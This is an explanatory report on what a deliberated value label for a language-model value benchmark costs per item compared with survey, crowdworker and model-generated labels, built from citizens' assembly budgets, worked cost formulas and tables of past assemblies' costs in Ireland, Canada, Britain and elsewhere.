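# What a deliberated value label costs per item, compared with survey, crowdworker and model-generated labels

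## Four kinds of value label and how their cost is counted

A value benchmark is a fixed set of questions or scenarios, called *items*, that researchers use to measure the values a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) expresses in its answers. According to the overview in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), some items apply moral theories such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, some draw on psychologists' accounts of moral judgment, and some retell disputes that people posted on Reddit for strangers to judge.

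To score a model's answers, an evaluator needs a *reference standard*, the set of answers that count as the benchmark's own. For an arithmetic test, this costs almost nothing because anyone can check the sums. For a disputed question of values, the evaluator has to use somebody's answer, and the choice of whose largely determines what the benchmark costs. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) distinguishes two common approaches. One uses an evaluation key, which fixes in advance what each answer counts as, much as a political quiz places people on a scale from left to right. The other compares the model's answers with data from a human population, which requires *labels*. A label is one answer to one item from one source, which may be a person, a group or a model.

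One item, the chat-history item, can illustrate all the methods. It proposes that an AI chatbot should use a person's past conversations to give the best service, "even if the user is not informed". Remembering past conversations makes a chatbot more useful, but using them without telling the user takes a decision away from that person. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab put this proposal to people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who rated it from 0 (oppose) to 10 (support).

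### Four ways to get an answer

In a deliberation, people learn about a question and discuss it before they answer. The Meta event was a Deliberative Poll, which surveys a sample of the public before and after that process. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. In the United States, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,082 people and found 1,357 who were interested; 968 of them were invited and 393 took part to the end. An advisory committee vetted briefing materials that set out the case for and against each of 38 proposals. Over a weekend, participants talked in small video groups, where software managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet members, and put questions to panels of competing experts. They then answered the survey again, and these second answers are the *deliberated verdict*. Support for the chat-history item fell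 from 43.7% to 34.0%, and opposition rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. The item's average rating fell by 0.97 points among participants and by 0.37 in a control group that only answered the two surveys, which leaves about 0.6 points attributable to the weekend itself. Other deliberative bodies, such as citizens' assemblies, may end in a joint recommendation instead of a tally. The method is still used for questions about AI. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) brought together 503 people from India and the United States in November 2025.

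A survey respondent answers the same question without deliberating first. The pollster chooses a sample to match a population and reports how the answers divide. For the chat-history item, the 43.7% who were in favour before the weekend are a fair approximation to an American survey label. It is imperfect because these people had already agreed to spend two days on the subject, and because YouGov recruits from a panel that anyone may join, whereas a probability panel draws its members at random. Benchmark designers seldom commission a survey, and most reuse an existing one. This is often the World Values Survey, an academic study that covers many countries and issues a new wave every five to ten years. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), for instance, treats the spread of human answers to 193 of that survey's questions as the ground truth. Such labels cost the designer next to nothing,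 but they exist only for questions that pollsters have already asked, so a wave that ran from 2017 to 2022 can't supply labels on chatbot memory.

Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. For *MM-SCALE* (2026), a benchmark of moral judgments about pictured situations, workers in the United States and Britain rated how acceptable actions were on a five-point scale. They earned about $12 an hour, and to qualify they needed more than 1,000 completed tasks, an approval rate above 95% and a pass on a qualifying exercise. A worker given the chat-history item would read one sentence and click a number. The task resembles a survey, but the answers represent only the people who took the job. For example, of the 544 workers who labelled clips for *MetaHarm* (2025), a dataset of harmful YouTube videos, five were 65 or older.

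The fourth source is another language model. The designer asks it to give its own verdict on an item, predict what some population would answer, or rate the item against written criteria, and keeps the reply as the label. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) used written criteria in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, where they set out to measure 28 tendencies in AI systems, ten of which are basic values such as security and tradition. Experts wrote the scoring criteria, GPT-4o wrote 8,376 items, and GPT-5.1 rated them all without seeing the rating that GPT-4o had stored. The two models' ratings, each a range on a seven-level scale, were identical for 30.5% of the items and within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This comparison checks whether two models apply the criteria alike, but it gives no evidence of what people would answer, which is the main doubt about model-generated labels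 of any kind.

### From the price of a label to the cost of an item

A reference standard with *N* items and *K* independent labels per item needs N × K labels in all. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) uses this product to measure a labelling budget. Korn and Welty (2026) observe in *Building better AI benchmarks* that most researchers settle for a K between 1 and 5. The American part of the Meta forum had an N of 38 and a K of 393.

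A labelling budget depends on the price per item, but people often quote the price per label. If a label costs $0.50 and each item needs ten, the item costs $5, and a thousand items cost $5,000. With one label per item, the price per label is the same but the total is a tenth as much. In MetaHarm, workers received $2 for viewing 25 videos, or 8 cents a label. Three workers viewed each video, which brought the cost to 24 cents a video. The whole job of 20,000 videos cost $6,000, or 30 cents a video, and the remaining 6 cents presumably went on platform fees and repeated work. The cost per item was therefore nearly four times the cost per label, even though K was only 3.

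The calculation so far leaves out spending that does not depend on the number of items. Somebody has to design the process, write the instructions, test them and report the results. These are *fixed costs*. The *marginal cost* is what one more item adds to the total. With F for the fixed costs and m for the marginal cost,

cost per item = F / N + m,

and where the designer buys labels one at a time at a price p, m is simply K × p. Suppose that the fixed costs are $2,000 and that each item again needs ten labels at $0.50. With 100 items the cost per item is $25. With 1,000 items it is $7, and with 10,000 it is $5.20. A cost per item therefore means little unless the N behind it comes with it.

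Deliberation fits the formula less neatly because nobody buys deliberated labels singly. An organiser recruits people for a weekend, and each of them answers everything on the agenda. In an invented example, 400 participants at $400 each, with everything included, would cost $160,000 and label 40 items. That is $10 for each of the 16,000 individual answers, or $4,000 for each of the 40 verdicts, and the cost per verdict is what matters to the benchmark. One more participant would cost about $400 and add a label to all 40 items. One more item would need no extra recruitment, but it would need its own briefing material and a share of everyone's time, which is naturally measured in *participant-hours* (one person taking part for one hour). If the weekend cannot be extended, the new item takes its participant-hours from the other 40, which reduces the discussion each item gets instead of raising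 the bill.

### How large value benchmarks are

The largest reference standards are several thousand times the size of the smallest. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is at the small end, with 65 policy proposals from four American Deliberative Polls. Benchmarks that reuse surveys have from about a hundred items to somewhat over a thousand. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) and *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) both use the World Values Survey, and *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) uses American polls by the Pew Research Center. Crowdworkers have supplied much larger sets. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) presents moral dilemmas with crowd annotations in several languages, and *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) uses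 a very large set of crowd judgments about everyday conduct, each made by one annotator.

Two well-known benchmarks use no human reference answers. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses a language model to extract pairs of prompts from the sections of Wikipedia that deal with controversies. The prompts in each pair ask for defences of opposite sides of an issue, and a judge model scores whether the two replies express the same view. People supplied 200 annotations, all to check the judge model. In *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), the models under test judge one another's replies against a written statement of values. An algorithm combines some 30,000 of these comparisons into a ranking, giving more weight to judges that themselves rank high. Human judgments served only to validate the method.

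| Work | Items | Source of the reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | 65 | Deliberation, 393 to 962 people per poll |
| *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* | 101 | Survey |
| *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* | 160 | Survey, 59 countries |
| *Beyond Marginal Distributions* | 193 | Survey |
| *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* | About 1,500 | Survey, thousands of people per poll |
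| *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* | 5,256 annotated instances | Crowdworkers |
| Romero and colleagues | 8,376 | Model, one rating per item |
| *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* | 251,334 | Crowdworkers, one per item |
| Chang and colleagues' EigenBench | 1,000 scenarios | None |
| Gupta and colleagues | 114,745 pairs | None |

Deliberating on every pair in VAL-Bench would take about 3,000 weekend forums like Meta's, at 38 proposals each. The benchmark reaches its size by instead measuring whether a model keeps to one position. Gupta and colleagues concede that a model can do well on that measure while holding values that many people would reject. A designer can't use a consistency score to find out whether the public would accept a model's answer to the chat-history item, however many pairs the score covers.

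Designers most readily cite coverage as their reason for wanting thousands of items. People ask models questions about every part of life, and a short list may miss the part where a model goes wrong. The number of combinations to cover also grows quickly. Romero and colleagues had 28 tendencies, ten settings for each and six bands of the scale to tell apart, which makes 1,680 combinations, so their 8,376 items come to only about five per combination. Another reason is that items need updating. An automatic process can rebuild its items whenever public debates move on, whereas Hewitt and colleagues had to leave out issues such as immigration because the facts had changed since the last poll. A benchmark also needs more items to detect smaller differences between models.

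Deliberation would not need to meet all of this demand. Gupta and colleagues had a model grade their issues for importance to society on a five-point scale. Nearly half received a 3, a grade whose examples include the quality of remastered films, and under 1% received a 5, the grade for matters such as racially segregated schools. If that share holds for the whole set, somewhat under a thousand issues would receive a 5. Issues like film remasters would not warrant a public deliberation, so the realistic comparison for a deliberated benchmark is with hundreds of items. Surveys also limit how many questions can be used. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* started with 257 questions, but pollsters had put only 161 of them to respondents in all 59 countries, and the paper dropped one of those because it was alone in its category.

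### Rules for a fair comparison

Budgets for different methods are comparable only if they cover the same things. The figure to compare is the *all-in cost*, which is everything spent to obtain usable reference answers, including recruitment, payments to participants, platform fees, materials, supervision, checking and discarded labels. Discarded labels alone can reverse a ranking. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and models can tell whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. But 23 of the 41 workers had answered too carelessly to keep, and all 41 had to be paid, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. That made local students cheaper, at $68.75. Per 100 *correct* answers, however, the crowdworkers cost less, at $59.82 against $85.13. Value items have no answer key, so the usable label is the sensible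 unit.

The total should include donated time, valued at the wage it would take to replace it. Students who label restaurant reviews or similar texts for a research group often work for course credit, as they did in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of labels for opinions in text, where their part took several weeks. Counting only payments would treat that labour as free, but a team without students to call on would have to pay for it. The same applies to the time a professor spends writing the briefing materials for a deliberation, or the month an engineer spends on the prompts for a labelling model. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* makes a related objection to treating the fee for calling a model as the whole cost of its labels.

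Prices should also be given in the currency the buyer paid, with the year and an equivalent in 2026 dollars. For an older foreign price, this means adjusting for inflation before converting. In the study of opinion labels, for example, crowdworkers cost £0.41 per text in 2026, including platform fees, with three labels for each text. At an assumed rate of $1.35 to the pound, that is about $0.55 per text, or $0.18 per label.

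## Building the budget for one deliberated verdict

The fullest published prices for deliberation come from *citizens' assemblies*. An assembly brings together roughly 50 to 250 people, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, discuss it over several days and make recommendations. It usually answers one broad question, and a benchmark needs verdicts on many narrow ones, but people, rooms and moderators cost much the same for both. An assembly's budget can therefore supply the unit prices. The remaining step is to work out how much of each resource a single item uses.

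*Frequently asked questions*, published by Involve, a British charity that runs public deliberations, includes an indicative budget for a local assembly of about 50 people who meet for 32 hours. Dividing each budget line by the total of about 1,600 participant-hours gives its cost per participant-hour.

| Line | Budget | Per participant-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Participants: invitations, selection, gifts, travel | £20,000–£30,000 | £12.50–£18.75 |
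| Expenses of experts and advisers | £500–£1,500 | £0.31–£0.94 |
| Venue, catering and accessibility | £7,500–£15,000 | £4.69–£9.38 |
| Preparation and design | £15,000–£25,000 | £9.38–£15.63 |
| Meetings: moderators and support staff | £20,000–£30,000 | £12.50–£18.75 |
| Reporting and contact with participants | £3,000–£6,000 | £1.88–£3.75 |
| Total | £66,000–£107,500 | £41.25–£67.19 |

At $1.35 to the pound, the total is $56 to $91 per participant-hour. This is probably too low for an organiser budgeting today. The budget is undated, and Involve's *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?* gives a higher range of £150,000 to £750,000. That range is higher partly because it allows for much larger bodies and for publicity and follow-up.

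Citizens in Power's *Citizens' Jury and Citizens' Assembly cost calculator* is a spreadsheet with no prices filled in, so it is mainly useful as a checklist. For each line, the organiser enters a day rate, a number of people and a number of days, and the sheet multiplies them. It lists several costs that are not in Involve's budget, including the organiser's own staff time, fundraising, evaluation, public relations, training for moderators and a contingency fund.

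### Recruitment

Most assemblies recruit by *civic lottery*. The organiser posts invitations to randomly chosen households, then holds a second draw among those who reply, so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, gender, education and area. The Sortition Foundation's *Sortition Services* (2025) describes writing to 15,000 households to recruit 50 members, or 300 letters per seat. Kapidžić (2024), in *How to organise a deliberative process at the local level?*, a guide for towns in Southeast Europe, suggests 4,000 to 10,000 addresses for 50 members. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* gives 10,000 to 30,000 as common for assemblies in general.

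The number of letters to send depends on the response rate. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who compared nearly 300 deliberative processes for the OECD, say response rates depend on how much the issue matters to people, how much time the organiser asks of them, and whether somebody with authority, such as a mayor or minister, signs the letter. A research group building a benchmark has no such signatory and no public decision to offer participants, so it should expect to send more letters per seat than a town council does.

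Involve's budget doesn't price recruitment separately, but its other figures give a range. Gifts of £75 a day for 50 people over four days come to £15,000, which leaves £5,000 to £15,000 of the participant line, or £100 to £300 a person, for invitations, selection and travel. The £100 figure looks too low, because 15,000 letters at an assumed 60p each for printing and postage would alone cost £180 per member. In 2026 the Police and Crime Commissioner for Cheshire hired a firm to recruit for four assemblies of up to 35 people each and to handle their vouchers. Stotles' *Recruitment for Citizen Assemblies CPA/SPU/2845P*, an entry in a database of public contracts, lists the work at £69,900. That is about £500 ($675) a person, which is above the range from Involve's budget, but it may include the vouchers themselves, in which case recruitment cost less.

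Some recruits don't turn up. The Sortition Foundation phones everyone before the event and replaces those who have dropped out. Maidstone Borough Council's *The Facilitation and Recruitment Services for the Citizens' Assembly* (2025) set a target of 45 recruits for an assembly of 35 to 40, so the price per attendee is 13% to 29% higher than the price per recruit. Recruiting people who ignore letters costs even more. For a citizens' jury (a smaller assembly) in Blackburn with Darwen, two staff members spent a day knocking on the doors of households that had already been invited. According to Involve's *Innovations in subnational climate mini publics in the UK* (2023), two people from those households joined the group, which is one staff-day per person.

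### Honoraria, moderators and the venue

An *honorarium* is a payment for taking part. Involve's *4. Inclusive*, one of a set of standards for assemblies, sets £50 a day as the minimum and £75 as desirable. In practice British organisers pay between £25 and £75, and one at the lower end added a £75 bonus for attending all four sessions, which is a cheap way to discourage people from leaving halfway. Kapidžić gives €25 to €40 a day (very roughly $30 to $45) as the average in Southeast Europe. The city of Boulder, Colorado, pays $1,000 for a whole assembly, according to New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025).

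If the 32 hours are spread over four days, a £75 honorarium covers eight hours, at £9.38 ($12.66) an hour. That is about what the crowdworkers on MM-SCALE earned. In Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė's comparison, 43% of the processes with data paid participants nothing, and most of those were local. But payment seems to bring in young people and people on low incomes who would otherwise stay away, so dropping it also changes whose values the benchmark records. Travel, childcare and interpretation cost extra, and paying for them matters for the same reason.

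Moderators cost more than honoraria in Involve's budget. Involve's standards allow at most nine members per moderator, preferably seven, while Kapidžić suggests one moderator for every eight to ten. At tables of eight, 50 people need about 200 moderator-hours over the 32 hours of the assembly. Dividing the budget's meetings line by that gives £100 to £150 ($135 to $200) per moderator-hour. This is well above a table moderator's pay because the line also covers the lead facilitator, the support staff, and their travel and accommodation. Going from seven people per table to nine would cut the moderator cost per participant-hour by 22%, but everyone would have less time to speak.

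The venue and catering add £4.69 to £9.38 per participant-hour, which at the top of the range is as much as the honorarium. An online event needs a platform and technical support instead, and some participants also need equipment. The organisers of a climate assembly in Blaenau Gwent, Wales, lent out laptops that housing associations had in storage.

Maidstone's contract suggests that these prices have risen, or that the indicative budget was always low. In July 2025 the council agreed to pay Involve £135,864 (£113,220 before VAT) to facilitate its four-day assembly. The price excluded recruitment, which the council had advertised as a separate lot and decided not to award. Involve's indicative budget allows at most £77,500 for everything except participants, and that is for a larger group.

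### Briefing, experts and design

Briefing materials have no standard price because assemblies pay for them as part of their general preparation costs. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that 48% of processes with a known preparation time needed at least 12 weeks to prepare materials and agendas, and nearly all needed at least five weeks. These preparations usually cover a single policy question.

The materials also have to be balanced, and someone independent has to check that they are. DemocracyNext recommends a content group of experts with differing views to assemble the information, and a separate oversight group to monitor the whole process. Citizens in Power's calculator has a budget line for each group. Involve's budget line for experts and advisers is small because it covers only their expenses. Public bodies can often get experts' time for free because the experts want to influence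 a decision. Experts have less reason to volunteer for a benchmark, and one that ranges from chatbot memory to medical ethics needs more of them.

An organiser can estimate the price per item from hours of work. Suppose a writer takes four hours to prepare a briefing that sets out the case for and against one item, and two reviewers from opposite sides each spend an hour checking it. At an assumed $50 an hour, the briefing costs $300. That would pay for about a page per item, without new research, a video or a translation.

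The other preparation and reporting costs are largely fixed. In Involve's budget, design, experts' expenses and reporting cost £18,500 to £32,500 ($25,000 to $44,000), including some materials. Evaluation, fees for an oversight group and the organiser's own staff would be extra. A fixed cost of $50,000 is therefore plausible but not generous for a modest project.

### From an event to a price per item

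For a deliberated verdict, the marginal cost in the previous section's formula has several components:

cost per item = F/N + B + gT(mw + s) + gmr(T/H)

Here F is the fixed cost, N the number of items and B the cost of one item's briefing. Each item goes to g groups of m people, who spend T hours on it. Participants receive an honorarium of w per hour, and each group has a moderator who costs s per hour. Recruiting one participant costs r, and each participant serves H hours in total.

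The third term is the cost of running the groups. Each hour, a group costs m × w in honoraria and s for its moderator, so g groups meeting for T hours cost gT(mw + s). The last term is the item's share of recruitment. Recruiting the g × m people who discuss the item costs gmr, but they also discuss other items during their H hours, so this item should bear only T/H of that cost.

Suppose that the chat-history item is one of 100 in a benchmark with fixed costs of $50,000, and that its briefing costs $300. Ten groups of eight discuss it for half an hour. Participants receive $20 an hour, a moderator costs $50 an hour, and each participant costs $30 to recruit and serves four hours. Then:

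- fixed costs: $50,000 / 100 = $500
- briefing: $300
- honoraria and moderators: 10 × 0.5 × (8 × $20 + $50) = $1,050
- recruitment: 10 × 8 × $30 × (0.5 / 4) = $300

The verdict costs $2,150 and is based on the votes of 80 people. All 100 verdicts would cost $215,000 and need 1,000 participants, since each person has time for only eight items.

The same formula is easier to check against a real budget if the last two terms are combined:

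cost per item = F/N + B + gmT(w + s/m + r/H)

The product gmT is the number of participant-hours the item uses, here 40. The bracket is the price of one participant-hour. With the assumed inputs, that price is $33.75, made up of $20.00 for the honorarium, $6.25 for a share of the moderator's pay and $7.50 for a share of recruitment costs.

Involve's budget gives a higher price. At the midpoint of its ranges, the honorarium is $12.66 per participant-hour, moderation is $21.09, and recruitment with travel is $8.44. Venue and catering add $9.49. The formula has no term for them, but they grow with the number of people and hours, so they belong with w. The total is $51.68 per participant-hour. The comparison below shows the resulting cost per item, with fixed costs and briefing kept at their assumed values and amounts rounded to the nearest $10.

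| Part of the cost per item | Assumed inputs | Involve's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $500 | $500 |
| Briefing | $300 | $300 |
| Honoraria | $800 | $510 |
| Venue and catering | none | $380 |
| Moderators | $250 | $840 |
| Recruitment and travel | $300 | $340 |
| Total | $2,150 | $2,870 |

The item costs about $2,400 at the low end of Involve's ranges and $3,330 at the high end. The biggest change is in moderation, where the assumed $50 an hour would pay for the person at the table but no one else working that day. If moderators now cost twice what Involve's budget implies, which is plausible given Maidstone's contract, the item would cost about $3,700.

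The recruitment cost per item hardly changes, although the price per recruit rises from $30 to $270, because each recruit now serves 32 hours instead of four. The price per recruit and the hours served have to come from the same kind of event. At Cheshire's $675 per person, recruitment adds about $840 to the cost of the item if everyone stays for 32 hours. If they stay for only four, it adds about $6,740, more than all the other costs together. A civic lottery makes sense for people who will serve for days, but it is far too expensive for an evening's work, and the organiser would have to use a cheaper source such as a survey panel.

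### Which line dominates

Each budget line's share of the total depends on the number of items, the number of groups and the time per item. The table below keeps Involve's prices, tables of eight, fixed costs of $50,000 and a briefing cost of $300. "Sessions" covers honoraria, moderators and the venue. Amounts are rounded, so some rows do not add up exactly.

| Items (N) | Groups (g) | Hours (T) | Fixed | Briefing | Sessions | Recruitment | Total per item |
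|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 | $500 | $300 | $1,730 | $340 | $2,870 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | $5,000 | $300 | $1,730 | $2,160 | $9,190 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | $50 | $300 | $1,730 | $340 | $2,420 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | $500 | $300 | $6,920 | $1,350 | $9,070 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | $500 | $300 | $8,650 | $1,690 | $11,140 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | $500 | $300 | $170 | $30 | $1,010 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | $50 | $300 | $170 | $30 | $560 |

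With few items, fixed costs dominate. Recruitment also becomes expensive, because ten items at half an hour each give participants only five hours of work, so H can't exceed five hours. If there is only one question, the whole cost falls on one verdict. Involve's *How much does a citizens’ jury cost?* puts the cost of a jury of 12 to 30 people, convened to reach one verdict, at £60,000 to £200,000.

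Going from 100 items to 1,000 saves only about $450 an item, because the fixed costs are then spread thinly and the rest is people's time, which doesn't get cheaper with volume. The saving may be even smaller in practice, because F is fixed only within a certain range and then jumps. A thousand items at ten groups each would take 1,250 people serving 32 hours each, the equivalent of 25 assemblies, and no organiser could run those with the management and oversight of one.

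The time per item and the number of groups affect the cost equally, since doubling either one doubles the participant-hours. Time is easier to underestimate, because T has to include all the paid time an item takes up, including presentations, questions to experts, voting and breaks. Kapidžić advises giving at least half of an assembly's time to discussion among its members, which implies that the rest may go elsewhere. If half an hour of discussion needs another half-hour for these other activities, the participants' part of the cost doubles and the item costs $4,930. The Meta forum put 38 proposals to its participants in one weekend. Even if that weekend had contained 16 working hours, each proposal would have had about 25 minutes, everything included. Half an hour is therefore realistic for a Deliberative Poll, but an assembly that gives four days to one question is a very different exercise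 and needs a larger budget.

More groups make the verdict more precise. If opinion on the chat-history item is evenly divided and the participants are treated as a random sample, ten groups (80 votes) give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Fifty groups (400 votes) reduce it to about five points, at nearly four times the cost per item. A single group of eight has a margin of about 35 points, which is too wide to measure how divided the public is. These margins are somewhat optimistic, since people who have talked together at one table may change their views together, and their votes then carry less information than the same number of independent votes.

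Briefing is the largest cost only in the last row, where a large benchmark gives each item to one small group. That design pays for reading material but very little deliberation. An organiser who can afford no more than $560 an item would probably do better with a smaller benchmark and several groups per item.

### Where such budgets go wrong

Donated time is the easiest cost to miss because nobody invoices for it. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, gave its assembly a budget of $150,000, but New America reports that the project was worth closer to half a million dollars once private contributions, help from nonprofit organisations and volunteered staff time were included. In Blaenau Gwent, partner organisations lent their own employees as moderators and kept paying them, and the speakers worked for free. At Involve's prices, free moderators would cut the cash cost of the chat-history item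 from $2,870 to about $2,030, but the accounts would then omit $840 of work.

Contract prices also leave out the client's labour. Nest, a British workplace pension scheme, hired a firm in October 2025 to help run an assembly of its members for £114,571 including VAT (Find a Tender, 2025). Nest's own staff were to lead the design, analysis and reporting, according to a notice on Stotles, but the price did not include their time. A benchmark budget can similarly leave out the time of a researcher who runs the project on a university salary. Three months of that researcher's time, at an assumed $10,000 a month, would add $300 to each of 100 items, as much as the briefings.

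Other budgets count only the honoraria, perhaps because survey and crowdwork budgets are mostly payments to the people who answer. In Involve's budget, the gifts are between 14% and 23% of the total. The share can be much smaller in a large official process. The Scottish Government's *Citizens’ Assembly of Scotland costs and Ministerial Papers* (2023) gives an itemised bill of £1.97 million for Scotland's Climate Assembly. Gifts, travel and subsistence for members and conveners came to £179,114, or 9%, while the secretariat that ran the assembly accounted for 45%. The bill excludes the time of civil servants who helped from their regular posts, because nobody had recorded their hours.

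The opposite mistake is to divide the total by too many items. Suppose an assembly costs £86,750, the midpoint of Involve's range, and issues 40 recommendations. That seems to be £2,170 ($2,930) each, close to the $2,870 calculated above. But if the members discussed only four broad themes and then approved the 40 recommendations in a closing vote, the assembly produced four deliberated verdicts at about £21,700 each. The votes on individual recommendations resemble survey answers from unusually well-informed people, which may be worth having but are not deliberated verdicts. The agenda usually shows whether the recommendations were discussed individually. Kapidžić reports that members of an assembly in Banja Luka, Bosnia and Herzegovina, drafted and debated recommendations on the fourth day, revised them on the fifth after hearing from politicians, and voted on the sixth, so the recommendations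 did get some discussion of their own. The number of members who discussed each topic also matters. Involve divided an assembly in Bristol into three subgroups with different topics, so a cost per topic there would cover the judgment of only a third of the members.

The last common error is to assume that one briefing can serve unrelated items. A good explanation of how chatbots store conversations might cost $2,000 to write and review, or $200 per item if it served the chat-history item and nine others about privacy and memory. It wouldn't help with an item on whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying with a patient, which involves different facts and needs different experts. If all 100 items differed that much, each would need its own $2,000 briefing, and the cost per item would rise from $2,870 to $4,570. A designer can reduce this cost by choosing clusters of items that share background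 facts, but the benchmark would then cover fewer subjects.

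## What past assemblies have cost per question decided

In the worked budget, the chat-history item cost $2,870 and used 40 participant-hours, or $72 per participant-hour including fixed costs and briefing. This estimate comes from an undated indicative budget and several assumptions, so it needs checking against what organisers have spent. Dividing an assembly's total cost by its participant-hours gives a comparable hourly figure. Dividing the total by the number of questions decided is closer to a cost per item, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a question.

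### The Irish assemblies

Ireland has unusually good public records of what assemblies cost, because its parliament, the Oireachtas, has convened several national ones and its members ask about the cost. In September 2025 the prime minister gave totals for five of them (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3*, 2025). The 2016–2018 assembly cost €2,049,099, the assembly on gender equality €1,501,532 and the assembly on drug use €1,642,056. The totals for the assemblies on Dublin (€657,134) and biodiversity loss (€953,227) are incomplete because the housing department paid part of the staff's wages, so the comparison below excludes them.

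Even the complete totals are uncertain. An earlier answer, in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2019), listed yearly costs for the 2016–2018 assembly that add up to €2,355,557, 15% more than the 2025 figure. Neither answer explains the difference.

The 2016–2018 assembly had 99 members and a chair. It dealt with five topics, including abortion and fixed-term parliaments, over about a dozen weekends, at an average cost of about €410,000 per topic.

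The gender equality assembly also had 99 members. It met in person for one afternoon and one weekend in early 2020, then moved online because of the pandemic. The meeting times in the Citizens' Assembly (2023) report add up to about 54 hours, excluding lunch breaks and optional evening sessions. Members agreed on 45 recommendations. The assembly cost €33,400 per recommendation and €280 per participant-hour.

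For the drugs assembly, the Citizens' Assembly (2024) reports 99 members, six weekends and 36 recommendations, which works out to €45,600 per recommendation. If each weekend lasted as long as the gender equality assembly's in-person weekend (a little over 11 hours), each member served about 68 hours, at a cost of €246 per member-hour. These rates assume full attendance. The Irish Times' *Funding to residential drug treatment should increase as alternative to custody* (2023) reports that 85 of the 100 members attended the last meeting, so each hour a member actually attended cost somewhat more.

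### Other assemblies and Involve's ranges

North American assemblies are mostly local. According to New America, an assembly on a land dispute in Petaluma, California, ran for five weekends and cost $450,000. If 40 people met for 14 hours each weekend, the cost was about $160 per participant-hour. For Fort Collins, the table below gives both the city's cash budget and a total that includes the value of donated time.

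*Ready, Set, Show*, a set of conference slides on 23 assemblies, adds several cases with both hours and budgets. The cheapest Canadian one was in Gibsons, a town of about 5,000 people in British Columbia, where 25 residents each spent 30 hours on how the town should plan for growth and housing. It cost CA$84,000 in total, or CA$112 per participant-hour. The slides also cover a Norwegian panel on the country's oil wealth. This panel resembles a value benchmark more than most assemblies do, because one of its three questions was which ethical values should guide the use of the money.

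Involve's price ranges can be converted in the same way, with some assumptions about hours. Both ends of its range for a citizens' assembly come to £94 per participant-hour if members serve 32 hours, as in its indicative budget. For a jury, which sits for two to seven days, the table assumes seven-hour days and pairs the lowest price with the smallest and shortest jury. Involve's *How much does a public dialogue cost?* prices a public dialogue, in which people explore an issue with specialists, at £200,000 to £450,000. Participants normally make no recommendations, so a dialogue has no cost per question decided.

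The dollar figures below assume $1.15 to the euro, $1.35 to the pound and $0.73 to the Canadian dollar. They also assume that Irish prices have risen by 25% since the first two Irish assemblies and by 7% since the drugs assembly. Figures for the other cases, which are recent or undated, are not adjusted for inflation.

| Process | Total | People | Hours | Decided | Per participant-hour | Per question or recommendation |
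|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2016–2018 | €2,049,099 | 99 | About 135 | 5 topics | €153 ($220) | €410,000 ($589,000) |
| Ireland, gender equality, 2020–2021 | €1,501,532 | 99 | 54 | 45 recommendations | €280 ($400) | €33,400 ($48,000) |
| Ireland, drugs, 2023 | €1,642,056 | 99 | About 68 | 36 recommendations | €246 ($300) | €45,600 ($56,000) |
| Catalonia, food and climate | €1.2 million | 100 | 36 | At least 26 recommendations | €333 ($380) | At most €46,200 ($53,000) |
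| Victoria and Saanich, municipal merger | CA$750,000 | 48 | 64 | 1 question | CA$244 ($178) | CA$750,000 ($548,000) |
| Burnaby, city plan | CA$550,000 | 40 | 52 | 24 recommendations | CA$264 ($193) | CA$22,900 ($16,700) |
| Gibsons, town plan | CA$84,000 | 25 | 30 | 1 question | CA$112 ($82) | CA$84,000 ($61,000) |
| Petaluma, land use | $450,000 | Not given | Five weekends | 1 question | Unknown | $450,000 |
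| Fort Collins | $150,000 in cash, about $500,000 in value | Not given | Not given | 1 question | Unknown | $150,000 to $500,000 |
| Norway, oil wealth | $365,000 | 66 | 55 | 3 questions | $101 | $122,000 |
| Bonn and Dresden, museums | $150,000 | 70 | 32 | 1 question | $67 | $150,000 |
| Berlin, transport | €23,000 | 26 | 24 | 1 question | €37 ($42) | €23,000 ($26,000) |
| Involve, assembly | £150,000–£750,000 | 50–250 | 32 (assumed) | Varies | £94 ($127) | Varies |
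| Involve, jury | £60,000–£200,000 | 12–30 | 14–49 | 1 verdict | £136–£357 ($184–$482) | £60,000–£200,000 ($81,000–$270,000) |
| Involve, public dialogue | £200,000–£450,000 | Not given | Not given | None | Unknown | None |

The worked budget's $72 per participant-hour is near the bottom of the range for past assemblies. Only the Berlin assembly and the two museum assemblies cost less, and the Irish assemblies cost three to six times as much.

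### Why the price of an hour varies

Part of the spread comes from differences in how staff time was counted. The Irish totals include the pay of the staff who ran each assembly, which made up 32% of the total for the 2016–2018 assembly, 38% for the one on drugs and 51% for the one on gender equality. The Gibsons budget mentions staff overtime, which suggests that the town's accounts left out ordinary salaries. A university ran the Berlin assembly as part of an EU-funded project, so the €23,000 probably leaves out most of the researchers' time.

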